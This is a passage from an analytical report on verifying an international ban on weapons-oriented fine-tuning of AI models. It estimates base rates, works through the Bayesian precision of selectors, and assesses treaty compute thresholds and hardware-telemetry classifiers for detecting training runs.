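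There are also two reasons the number could be lower. First, an exemption for declared military laboratories would remove most of the projects above from the prohibited total. Second, a monitor can only flag runs that it observes. Many of the Chinese notices specify networks with no internet connection, and a commercial cloud company would have no record of a run on such a network. The base rate among observed runs could therefore be much lower than the base rate among all runs.

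A ban would also eliminate most of the papers and tenders that now serve as evidence, whether or not the work continued. The ChatBIT and Salute-LLM teams published because no agreement stopped them.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

None of these cases concerns making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but this is very weak evidence that nobody attempts it. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, so a government that fine-tuned a model for such a programme would be very unlikely to advertise for a contractor or send a paper to a journal. A terrorist group would be very unlikely to do so either. A search through tenders, patents and publications would therefore miss these runs.

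It makes sense to count fine-tuning runs for chemical or biological weapons separately from conventional military ones, partly because a single run could do so much more harm. There could be zero in a given year, or ten, or more, and no public count narrows it down. The lawful runs that resemble them also differ. A selector for targeting models may wrongly flag models for traffic cameras or crop surveys, while one for chemical weapons work may wrongly flag runs by drug companies and toxicologists. If a monitor put both kinds of prohibited run in one total, it could miss every chemical or biological run and still appear to perform well because it caught many routine military ones.

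### A range for the prohibited runs

A low estimate for all weapons-oriented runs might assume ten models a year and three runs for each:

$$10\times 3=30\ \text{runs a year.}$$

For a high estimate, the PLA's 2,857 AI contracts over two years make about 1,430 a year. If one in ten involved fine-tuning a civilian model for weapons, and each model took as many runs as EdgeRunner 20B, the total would be

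$$1{,}430\times 0.10\times 40\approx 5{,}700\ \text{runs a year.}$$

That would come from one military's unclassified contracts alone. With one contract in forty and three runs per model, the same calculation gives 107 runs. The shares of one in ten and one in forty are guesses, since the notices rarely give enough detail to tell how a supplier will build its product.

The illustrative figure of 100 weapons-oriented runs a year is in the lower part of this range and seems reasonable if an agreement exempts some declared military work. With 3 million legitimate runs, the base rate is then about 1 in 30,000, or 0.0033 percent. Totals of 10 or 1,000 weapons-oriented runs are just as easy to defend.

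### From base rate to precision

Suppose that $W$ weapons-oriented runs and $L$ legitimate runs take place in a year. A selector has detection rate $d$, the share of weapons-oriented runs that it flags, and false-positive rate $f$, the share of legitimate runs that it flags. It will then flag $dW$ weapons-oriented runs and $fL$ legitimate ones. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are weapons-oriented:

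$$\text{precision}=\frac{dW}{dW+fL}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of runs brings in the base rate $b=W/(W+L)$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that a run is weapons-oriented before the selector evaluates it, and the precision is that probability after the selector flags it.

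The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of weapons-oriented runs with the number of legitimate ones. Among flagged runs, the odds are

$$\frac{dW}{fL}=\frac{W}{L}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend on the number of runs of each kind. The second is the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which depends only on the selector. Odds of $o$ correspond to a precision of $o/(1+o)$.

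Take a selector that detects 90 percent of weapons-oriented runs and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. The prior odds are 1 to 30,000, which gives

$$\frac{1}{30{,}000}\times 90=\frac{1}{333}.$$

A flagged run is still 333 times more likely to be lawful than prohibited. In a year, the selector would produce 90 true flags and 30,000 false ones, a precision of 0.3 percent. Inspectors would receive about 82 flags a day, with a correct one every four days on average.

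If a second selector with a likelihood ratio of 90 flagged the same run, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first selector's, the odds would rise to 8,100 to 30,000, a probability of about 21 percent. In practice the mistakes are often related. A lawful run that is unusually large for its owner might trigger both a rule about size and a rule about power use for the same reason, in which case the second flag would add very little.

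### How few false positives would be enough

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90 percent and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flags per true one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 90 | 90,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 1% | 90 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 334 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% | 34 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 300 | 23% | 4.3 |

At 0.01 percent the numbers start to look workable, with slightly more than one flag a day and nearly one in four correct. For half of all flags to be correct, the false flags would have to number 90 as well:

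$$f=\frac{90}{3{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{33{,}000}.$$

That is a false-positive rate of 0.003 percent. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the selector could wrongly flag only ten legitimate runs a year, or one in 300,000.

A developer would have trouble even demonstrating such a rate. If a selector checks $n$ legitimate runs and flags none of them, then by a standard statistical rule its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 33,000, the developer would need to test about 100,000 varied legitimate runs without a false flag. After 1,000 runs with no false flags, the real rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 9,000 false flags a year.

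There may also be an error rate that no selector can get below. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, sets out the general statistical result that when two sources can produce the same observation, some errors are unavoidable, and how many depends on how much the sources overlap. A better method can make better use of the evidence but cannot recover information missing from it.

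A highway agency and an artillery unit might both fine-tune a model to find trucks. If their runs have the same size, hardware and declared base model, a monitor that sees only those facts must flag both or neither. If one legitimate run in 1,000 looks the same to the monitor as a typical weapons-oriented run, flagging the weapons-oriented runs also produces at least 3,000 false flags. Precision then cannot exceed 3.2 percent, even if the monitor catches all 100 weapons-oriented runs. It can improve only if the monitor observes something else about the runs.

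Holding detection at 90 percent in the table is also optimistic. Most selectors give each run a score and flag those above a threshold, and raising the threshold removes true flags as well as false ones. If a stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and detection from 90 percent to 30 percent, precision would rise from 0.3 percent to 9 percent. Inspectors would have 330 flags to check instead of 30,090, but the selector would miss 70 of the 100 weapons-oriented runs instead of ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed run can do. The stricter threshold might be tolerable for a model that helps to aim artillery, but probably not for one that helps to develop a biological weapon.

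### What an uncertain base rate does

Estimates of the number of weapons-oriented runs vary far more than a selector is likely to improve. The next table gives the precision for three such totals, again assuming 90 percent detection and 3 million legitimate runs.

| Weapons-oriented runs a year | 3% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Rate at which half of flags are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
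| 10 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 23% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 23% | 75% | 1 in 3,300 |

Having ten times as many weapons-oriented runs raises precision as much as cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth. Ordinary improvements to a selector raise it much less. In the illustrative case, raising detection from 90 to 99 percent would increase precision from 0.30 to 0.33 percent, and reducing false positives from 1 to 0.9 percent would do about the same. With the same selector, an increase from 10 weapons-oriented runs to 1,000 would raise precision from 0.03 to 2.9 percent.

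The uncertainty about the number of lawful runs matters less. If there were 2 million instead of 3 million, precision would be 0.45 percent, and if there were 5 million, it would be 0.18 percent. Only the extreme totals would change it much. Half a million lawful runs would make it six times higher, and 30 million would make it ten times lower.

Nobody can predict the precision of the flags, but the amount of work is much easier to predict because nearly all of it comes from lawful runs. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, reviewers would face about 30,000 false flags whether there were 10 weapons-oriented runs or 1,000. A government could therefore decide how many reviewers to hire without knowing the number of weapons-oriented runs, but it could not promise that the reviewers would find any.

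Inspectors could not work out the number of prohibited runs from the number of flags. Chance alone would make the number of false flags vary by about 170 in a typical year, which is more than the 81 extra flags produced by 100 weapons-oriented runs instead of 10. A small error in the estimated false-positive rate would also hide the difference. If the true rate were 1.003 percent instead of 1 percent, there would be 90 more false flags, as many as the true flags from 100 weapons-oriented runs. Inspectors would learn the base rate only by investigating runs thoroughly, including some chosen at random.

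Grouping makes the numbers less steady still. If each weapons project needed 40 runs, as EdgeRunner's model did, 100 runs a year would amount to two or three projects. A selector with only a 10 percent chance of catching each run might then seem sufficient, because its chance of flagging at least one run in a project would be

$$1-0.9^{40}\approx 98.5\%.$$

But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a lawful project with 40 runs would also have a probability of $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent, of being flagged at least once. Both calculations assume that runs are flagged independently, but runs in one project usually share a base model, a set of chips and an owner, so a selector is more likely to flag nearly all of them or nearly none. A selector with an average detection rate of 90 percent could therefore miss every run in a year's only large weapons project.

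### Why a published precision does not carry over

Developers usually test a selector on a collection that contains many examples of what they want to find. In a test with 500 weapons-oriented runs and 500 legitimate ones, a selector that detects 90 percent of the former and wrongly flags 1 percent of the latter would flag 450 weapons-oriented runs and five legitimate ones, a precision of 98.9 percent. With the same error rates, among 100 weapons-oriented runs and 3 million legitimate ones, it would flag 90 weapons-oriented runs and 30,000 legitimate ones, a precision of 0.3 percent.

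Schnell works through a similar example with student essays. A detector catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If half the essays come from AI, 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only 1 percent come from AI, it flags 95 AI-written essays and 495 human ones out of 10,000, so 16 percent of its flags are correct. Weapons-oriented runs in the illustrative case are 300 times rarer still, at 1 in 30,000, and at that rate fewer than one in 1,500 of the detector's flags would be correct.

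A published precision is of almost no use to an inspector unless the test's composition is known, because the composition is needed to calculate the precision to expect in use. A precision of 98.9 percent means odds of 90 to 1 among flagged runs. The test had equal numbers of weapons-oriented and legitimate runs, so its prior odds were 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio must be 90. Multiplying that by the real prior odds of 1 to 30,000 gives odds of about 1 to 333, or a precision of about 0.3 percent.

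Accuracy, the share of all runs that a selector classifies correctly, is even more misleading. A selector that never flags anything would be right about all 3 million legitimate runs and wrong about the 100 others, so it would be 99.997 percent accurate.

Detection and false-positive rates are better figures to publish because they do not depend on the base rate, but they can still change when the population changes. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. One likely cause was that many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable phrases. Another team, which built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test,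 reported almost perfect results and no disadvantage for non-native writers.

Fine-tuning runs are at least as varied as essays, so a selector tested on one university's cluster may behave quite differently on runs from hospitals, hobbyists and car makers. Error rates measured for classifiers that read hardware signals may not hold elsewhere either. The detection rate is especially doubtful, because few developers will have real weapons-oriented runs to test on. Most will have to use imitations or published military projects, whose makers were not trying to hide what they were doing.

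## Selecting runs by size

A size threshold is the simplest content-blind selector: inspectors review only the runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Such thresholds are a poor way to find weapons-oriented fine-tuning, because nearly all of it is probably too small to reach them, though prominent proposals for limiting AI by treaty depend on them. On rough assumptions, a threshold of $10^{22}$ operations would exempt 99.9 percent of lawful runs but also miss about 98 of the 100 weapons-oriented ones. A threshold works better for long reinforcement learning runs on very large models, which are unusual.

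### Estimating a run's computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. When a model reads one token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs 2 FLOP per weight. Training then works backwards from the model's error. At every layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before, and how the error depends on each weight, which it needs in order to update that weight. Each of these calculations costs another 2 FLOP per weight. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens (counting a token again each time the training passes over it), full fine-tuning therefore takes

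$$C\approx 6ND.$$

Some models use only part of their weights for any one token. For these, $N$ is the number of active weights, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies.

With an adapter, the original weights stay frozen, so the training software can skip the calculation that would update them. It still has to pass the error back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter's weights in earlier ones. That leaves 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass:

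$$C\approx 4ND.$$

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* derives the ratio more exactly. For a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, full fine-tuning needs $3n^2$ multiply-and-add steps per token, and an adapter of rank $r$ needs $2n^2+6nr$. An adapter saves a great deal of memory, but with $n=4{,}096$ and $r=16$ it still takes 67 percent as much computation as full fine-tuning. *DATE-LM* (2025) and *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) count the operations in much the same way.

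Take a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens. Full fine-tuning needs

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{8}=4.2\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An H100 can reach about $10^{15}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but $4\times10^{14}$ is more realistic, and *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes the same rate. At that rate, the run would take 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours, on one chip. Training an adapter would take about 19 hours. The full model would not fit in one H100's memory, so a developer would split the work across several chips. Sixteen would finish the run in under two hours.

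An outside monitor can usually see how many chips ran and for how long, but not the model's size or the number of training tokens. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's maximum speed gives an upper limit on the computation, but often a very loose one. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can tell which texts a model was trained on, tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens in three passes. The formula gives $2.6\times10^{17}$ FLOP. The run took one to two hours on three A100s, which could have done 13 to 26 times as much computation in that time. A threshold based on chip-hours would therefore flag some lawful runs merely because their software was inefficient.

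### A military model and a civilian one

EdgeRunner 20B, the American military model, is one of the few with enough published detail to estimate. FitzGerald and colleagues passed ten times through 1.6 million records, packed into sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every record had filled a whole sequence, that would make

$$1.6\times10^{6}\times4{,}096\times10\approx6.6\times10^{10}\ \text{tokens}.$$

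The underlying model uses about 3.6 billion of its 20 billion weights for each token, which gives an upper limit of $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Counting all 20 billion weights would raise the limit to $7.9\times10^{21}$. The run's actual compute was probably much lower, because the records were questions and answers, and several would usually fit into one sequence. At 400 tokens a record, the run would have taken about $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP.

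Salute-LLM, the South Korean defence model, took about the same amount of compute. Park and colleagues report roughly 166 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 for all four stages. The first stage provides a check on the method, since its 107 million tokens and 8 billion weights imply $5.1\times10^{18}$ FLOP. It took four chip-hours, which works out to $3.6\times10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, close to the rate assumed for the H100. At that rate, all four stages took about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP.

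*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes a civilian counterpart, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on documents about the energy industry. The training took about six days on four A100s, or $2.6\times10^{20}$ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A monitor that knew only the size of these three projects could not tell which one was civilian.

Some lawful adaptations are much larger than any of them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,100 H200 chip-hours for one stage of further training on 974 billion tokens, and 17,200 for training on worked examples. At $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, these come to $3.6\times10^{22}$ and $2.5\times10^{22}$ operations.

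| Run | Purpose | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| 2.8-billion-parameter model | Academic study | $3\times10^{17}$ |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens | Worked example | $4\times10^{19}$ |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Military | $1\times10^{20}$ to $1.4\times10^{21}$ |
| Salute-LLM, all stages | Military | $2\times10^{20}$ |
| EnergyGPT | Energy industry | $3\times10^{20}$ |
| Indic model, largest stage | Indian languages | $4\times10^{22}$ |

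### Proposed thresholds

The most detailed treaty text with size thresholds comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

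The draft treaty in their appendix adds a stricter limit for fine-tuning, banning post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. It counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, so the limit would apply to anyone fine-tuning one of today's open models. The weights of many powerful models are already public, so the treaty can't stop people from using them, but it is meant to stop people from modifying them heavily.

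Above $10^{22}$, a run's size only triggers a review. The developer would have to report all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A hospital that trained on patient records above this threshold would therefore have to show them to foreign inspectors, although the draft allows exceptions for medical technology and some other uses.

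The proposal also limits chips. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second each, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16\times4\times10^{14}}\approx1.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or 18 days. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days by assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent use of the chips' maximum speed. They accept that unmonitored chips could cross the lower threshold. Their aim is to make $10^{24}$ impractical, and on their assumptions 16 chips would need two years to get there.

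Sixteen chips are plenty for fine-tuning. They could repeat the 70-billion-parameter example about 240 times in those 18 days. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form, so a developer could probably train an adapter for one without exceeding the limit. Smaller adapters need far less, and *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes training them on a phone.

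Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for even larger projects, those using thousands of chips, so that verification would not intrude on smaller ones. Two thousand chips running for two months at the same rate would perform about $4\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter example.

It would be unfair to fault either proposal for this. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and they set their threshold at $10^{22}$ partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A country that adopted their rules to control weapons-oriented fine-tuning would be using them for a different purpose.

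### What each threshold would catch

No survey of run sizes exists, so any estimate of these shares needs an assumed distribution. Suppose the median lawful run takes $10^{18}$ FLOP and run sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds within a factor of 20 of the median. For weapons-oriented runs, suppose a median of $10^{20}$ FLOP, in line with the published military language models, and two-thirds within a factor of 10. The table applies these assumptions to 3 million lawful and 100 weapons-oriented runs.

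| Threshold (FLOP) | Lawful runs above it | Weapons-oriented runs above it | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10^{20}$ | 185,000 (6%) | 50 | 8 | 0.03% |
| $10^{21}$ | 31,000 (1%) | 16 | 15 | 0.05% |
| $10^{22}$ | 3,100 (0.1%) | 2 | 22 | 0.07% |
| $10^{23}$ | 180 (0.006%) | 0.1 | 22 | 0.07% |
| $10^{24}$ | 6 (0.0002%) | 0.003 | 16 | 0.05% |

The share of lawful runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP could easily be ten times higher or lower. A run of that size takes about 6,900 H100-hours, which costs roughly $14,000 at $2 an hour. Few hobbyists or hospitals would spend that much on one run, but an AI company might do so every day.

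One objection to size thresholds is that they remove prohibited runs from review along with lawful ones. On these assumptions, a run above $10^{22}$ is still 22 times as likely to be weapons-oriented as a run picked at random. But inspectors would have only eight or nine runs a day to review at that threshold, and they would find two of the 100 weapons-oriented runs a year. To catch half of them, they would have to lower the threshold to $10^{20}$ and review 185,000 lawful runs.

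Even the likelihood ratio of 22 may be too high, because teams are more likely to publish their flagship models than their small internal ones, so the known military projects may be unusually large. If weapons-oriented runs were the same size as lawful ones, the ratio would be 1 at every threshold, and a $10^{22}$ rule would catch one weapons-oriented run about every ten years.

A monitor could instead use size to clear the very smallest runs. Clearing everything below $10^{18}$ would remove half of the lawful runs, 1.5 million of them, and on the same assumptions only two of the weapons-oriented ones. This looks like a much better bargain, but the assumptions come from language models. Image models can be far smaller. Suppose that a model which spots vehicles needs $10^{11}$ operations to process one picture, and three times that to train on it. A hundred passes through 20,000 pictures would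 take

$$3\times10^{11}\times20{,}000\times100=6\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A rule that cleared small runs might well clear the Chinese image model for drone targeting.

Developers can also shrink a run or divide it. EdgeRunner's team got the best results with five to ten passes through the data, but one of their single-pass runs matched the released model within the margin of error on all four military tests, at the middle reasoning setting. Using less data or a smaller base model would reduce compute further. A developer could also train to just under the threshold, save the result and start a new run from it. The draft treaty counts large searches over training settings as a training run, which would help against some of these tactics if inspectors knew which runs belonged together. Yet even 40 runs of EdgeRunner's likely size would total only $5.6\times10^{21}$.

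Thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could get the results of a $10^{22}$ run with $3.7\times10^{20}$. They propose restricting AI research to prevent such improvements, and their draft allows officials to lower the thresholds. Lowering them that far would put runs of about EnergyGPT's size close to the threshold for review.

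### Long reinforcement learning runs

The best argument for size thresholds is that the most dangerous adaptations may also be the largest. A model that can plan and carry out a long technical project is far more worrying than one that answers questions about army manuals, and developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to carry out such projects. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per active weight for each training token instead of 6, because the model must also generate the text. Methods that compare the model with an older copy of itself add another 2 FLOP.

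*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a single run of 100,000 chip-hours and gives the same figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. At the usual rate of $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, that is $1.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP. A separate calculation for the DeepSeek model gives a similar result. Scher and colleagues put its pre-training at about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and its reinforcement learning took 3.75 percent as much, or $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP. By either figure, the run would fall under the draft treaty's ban on large post-training runs.

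Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more recent case, with thousands of chips and a cost of $2.6 million for the larger of two models. It has 42 billion active weights and trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens at each step. Over the 30 steps in the published timeline, training and text generation come to

$$8\times(4.2\times10^{10})\times(9.6\times10^{10})\approx3.2\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

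The estimate based on cost is much larger. At $2 an hour, $2.6 million would pay for 1.3 million chip-hours, enough for $1.9\times10^{24}$ operations at the usual rate. Most of the gap is probably because the chips worked far below that rate while they generated text or waited for the model's tools. The token count also leaves out grading, which made up 12.7 percent of the cost, and discarded attempts. Both estimates are above $10^{22}$, but only the cost-based one is above the limits of $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$. Xiaomi's smaller model is borderline even at $10^{22}$, because its training alone took about $8.6\times10^{21}$ operations and adding the generated text raises that to $1.2\times10^{22}$.

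If a weapons programme needed a run as large as these, inspectors could pick out the run by its size, and there are probably few enough such runs for them to examine each one. They would still have to check what each run was training the model to do. Cybersecurity tasks made up only 4 percent of the training in Xiaomi's run, and a military developer could similarly mix a small share of weapons tasks into a civilian project.

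Some reinforcement learning runs are small, however. The Indic model's took 763 chip-hours, or about $1.1\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Adapters also reduce the number of chips that a long run needs at once. Thinking Machines found that even the smallest adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and predicted that adapters could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results. Sixteen H100s would need about 260 days to supply 100,000 chip-hours, or about 195 if an adapter saved a quarter of the arithmetic. That is slow, but a patient government could complete such a run on a cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

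A weapons developer may not need a large run if someone else has already done one. Xiaomi released a 9-billion-parameter model distilled from MiMo-V2.6, along with training tasks and software. A weapons developer could train an adapter for that model on 100 million tokens using $3.6\times10^{18}$ FLOP, about 1/9,000 of the token-based estimate for Xiaomi's own run. A size threshold would flag Xiaomi's lawful run and miss the weapons developer's.

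## Selecting runs by hardware signals

A chip training a model draws power differently from one only running a model, even when the training run is small. A monitor that reads hardware signals could therefore detect fine-tuning runs far below any size threshold. Three studies from 2026 detected training this way, with accuracies or detection rates of 96 percent or more. But lawful and weapons-oriented fine-tuning produce the same signals, so a monitor on every chip would flag nearly all of the 3 million lawful runs along with the 100 prohibited ones.

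### What the instruments record

Telemetry is the easiest hardware signal to collect. Nvidia's chips provide nine useful readings through a built-in interface: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting them once a second does not slow the chip, and they contain no training data or weights. Inspectors who distrust the operator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on these readings.

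Inspectors could instead bring their own instruments. A current probe, a coil clamped around the cables supplying a chip, can take millions of readings a second. A power meter on the feed to a whole data centre takes perhaps ten, and each reading is the total power used by everything running inside.

Training stands out from ordinary use of a model because it adds two steps, the backward pass and the weight update. Because of the backward pass, full fine-tuning takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, and training an adapter takes about twice as much. The weight update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its current dips briefly. A run may repeat this training cycle thousands of times.

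In a large run, the chips must also exchange results in every cycle. Kimpson and colleagues describe a rhythm of about one cycle a second, with power falling by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. Inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds and removes them at every step.

Prompt processing, in which a model reads its input before it starts to answer, is the ordinary work most easily mistaken for training. It involves the same dense arithmetic as training's forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip, and 35 percent of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. A single average is therefore not enough to identify training, and the successful classifiers use changes in the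 readings over time.

### How well the signals detect training

For their main test, Rahman and Tajdari collected telemetry from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees) to label each window as training or not. On runs not used to train it, the classifier labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows as training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

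Those figures include 421 training runs that the researchers disguised. All three studies found disguised runs harder to detect. On undisguised work, the classifier made no errors on eight of the nine chip types, even when it was trained only on data from the other types, and it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth. An earlier version averaged 97.6 percent accuracy on kinds of undisguised work missing from its training data. That figure is probably the best guide to real use, because data centres run a much wider variety of work than the researchers could test.

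In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Each model ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, adapter training, and training that processes several batches before each update. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before, compared with 55 percent for labelling everything as training.

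This was a demanding test, since all the inference was prompt processing on batches of the same size as in training. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so the result didn't depend on a very fast probe.

The evidence is limited because every recording came from one chip in one laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested two published versions of the classifier on new recordings from an H200. The version trained only on undisguised work labelled 2.4 percent of ordinary prompt processing as training, while the version also trained on disguised runs labelled all of it as training. This was a hard test because Kimpson used a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. Still, an inspector could not have predicted from the published results which version would perform badly.

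Kimpson and colleagues simulated readings for a whole data centre, because real measurements at that scale are proprietary. One large job accounts for 90 percent of the peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector classifies the large job as training or inference. It looks for a regular rhythm and tracks changes in its speed, which occur in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link is congested. In any five-minute window, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed rhythm fell from 98 percent to 59 percent when the rhythm drifted slightly.

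A facility meter of this kind would miss most fine-tuning. The small fine-tuning runs in the simulation are present whether or not the large job is training, so the researchers' threshold treats them as normal background. Each accounts for only about 1.25 percent of the peak AI power. A run on a single chip gives an even weaker signal, because there are no other chips to exchange results with. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm of training changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. The alarm would therefore miss both a hospital and a weapons developer fine-tuning a model on a few rented chips.

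Neither of the two chip-level studies lists reinforcement learning among its categories of training, although it is the training method most likely to resemble inference. Ansari warns more generally that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as the two become more alike.

### Why correct detections become false positives

All three studies measure how well a monitor can detect training. Detecting training is useful for enforcing a limit on training frontier models. Under a ban on weapons-oriented adaptation, however, a hospital's fine-tuning run is a false positive even if the classifier correctly identifies it as training. Gargiulo and Kulp labeled both full fine-tuning and adapter training "training", and Rahman and Tajdari gave their 42 undisguised adapter runs the same label.

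Suppose that inspectors had telemetry from every chip, and that the classifier flagged 98.9 percent of fine-tuning runs of either kind. They would receive

$$3{,}000{,}000\times0.989=2{,}967{,}000$$

flags on lawful runs and 99 on weapons-oriented ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1, because both kinds of run would be flagged equally often, and the precision would stay at the base rate of 0.0033 percent. A perfect classifier would flag all 3 million lawful runs. Further improvement in detecting training therefore can't make this selector any better at finding weapons work.

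In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the current it draws while doing that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. The monitor therefore doesn't need to recognise training. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, on which the declared work was generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. The monitor flagged every window of ordinary training in the development recordings, although it had not learned from any examples of training.

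An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. This approach could work well in a data centre that has promised to run only inference, where any fine-tuning would be worth asking about.

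The monitor would work much less well where fine-tuning is allowed. Inspectors would have to include permitted fine-tuning in the reference recordings, and the monitor would then accept other runs that look like it. When Kimpson put enough full fine-tuning into the reference, the monitor stopped flagging a separate full fine-tuning run. The reference also needs recordings from several days. In an exploratory check using references made from a few minutes of text generation on one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

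### From windows to runs

The published error rates apply to short windows, whereas inspectors have to decide about whole runs or facilities. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a data centre that did only inference would produce

$$288\times0.01\approx2.9$$

false alarms a day on average, or more than 1,000 a year. The telemetry classifier uses 30-second windows, of which there are 2,880 in a day. At 3.06 percent, a chip that never trained anything would produce 88 false flags a day, and 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000.

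These are averages, and the alarms would probably not be spread evenly. If errors in different windows were unrelated, the data centre would have a 5.5 percent chance of a day without a false alarm, but work that sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a regular cycle, including a repetitive non-AI calculation and a stream of requests arriving at fixed intervals. All three classifiers they tried on these loads labelled each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. An operator with work like that would face almost constant alarms.

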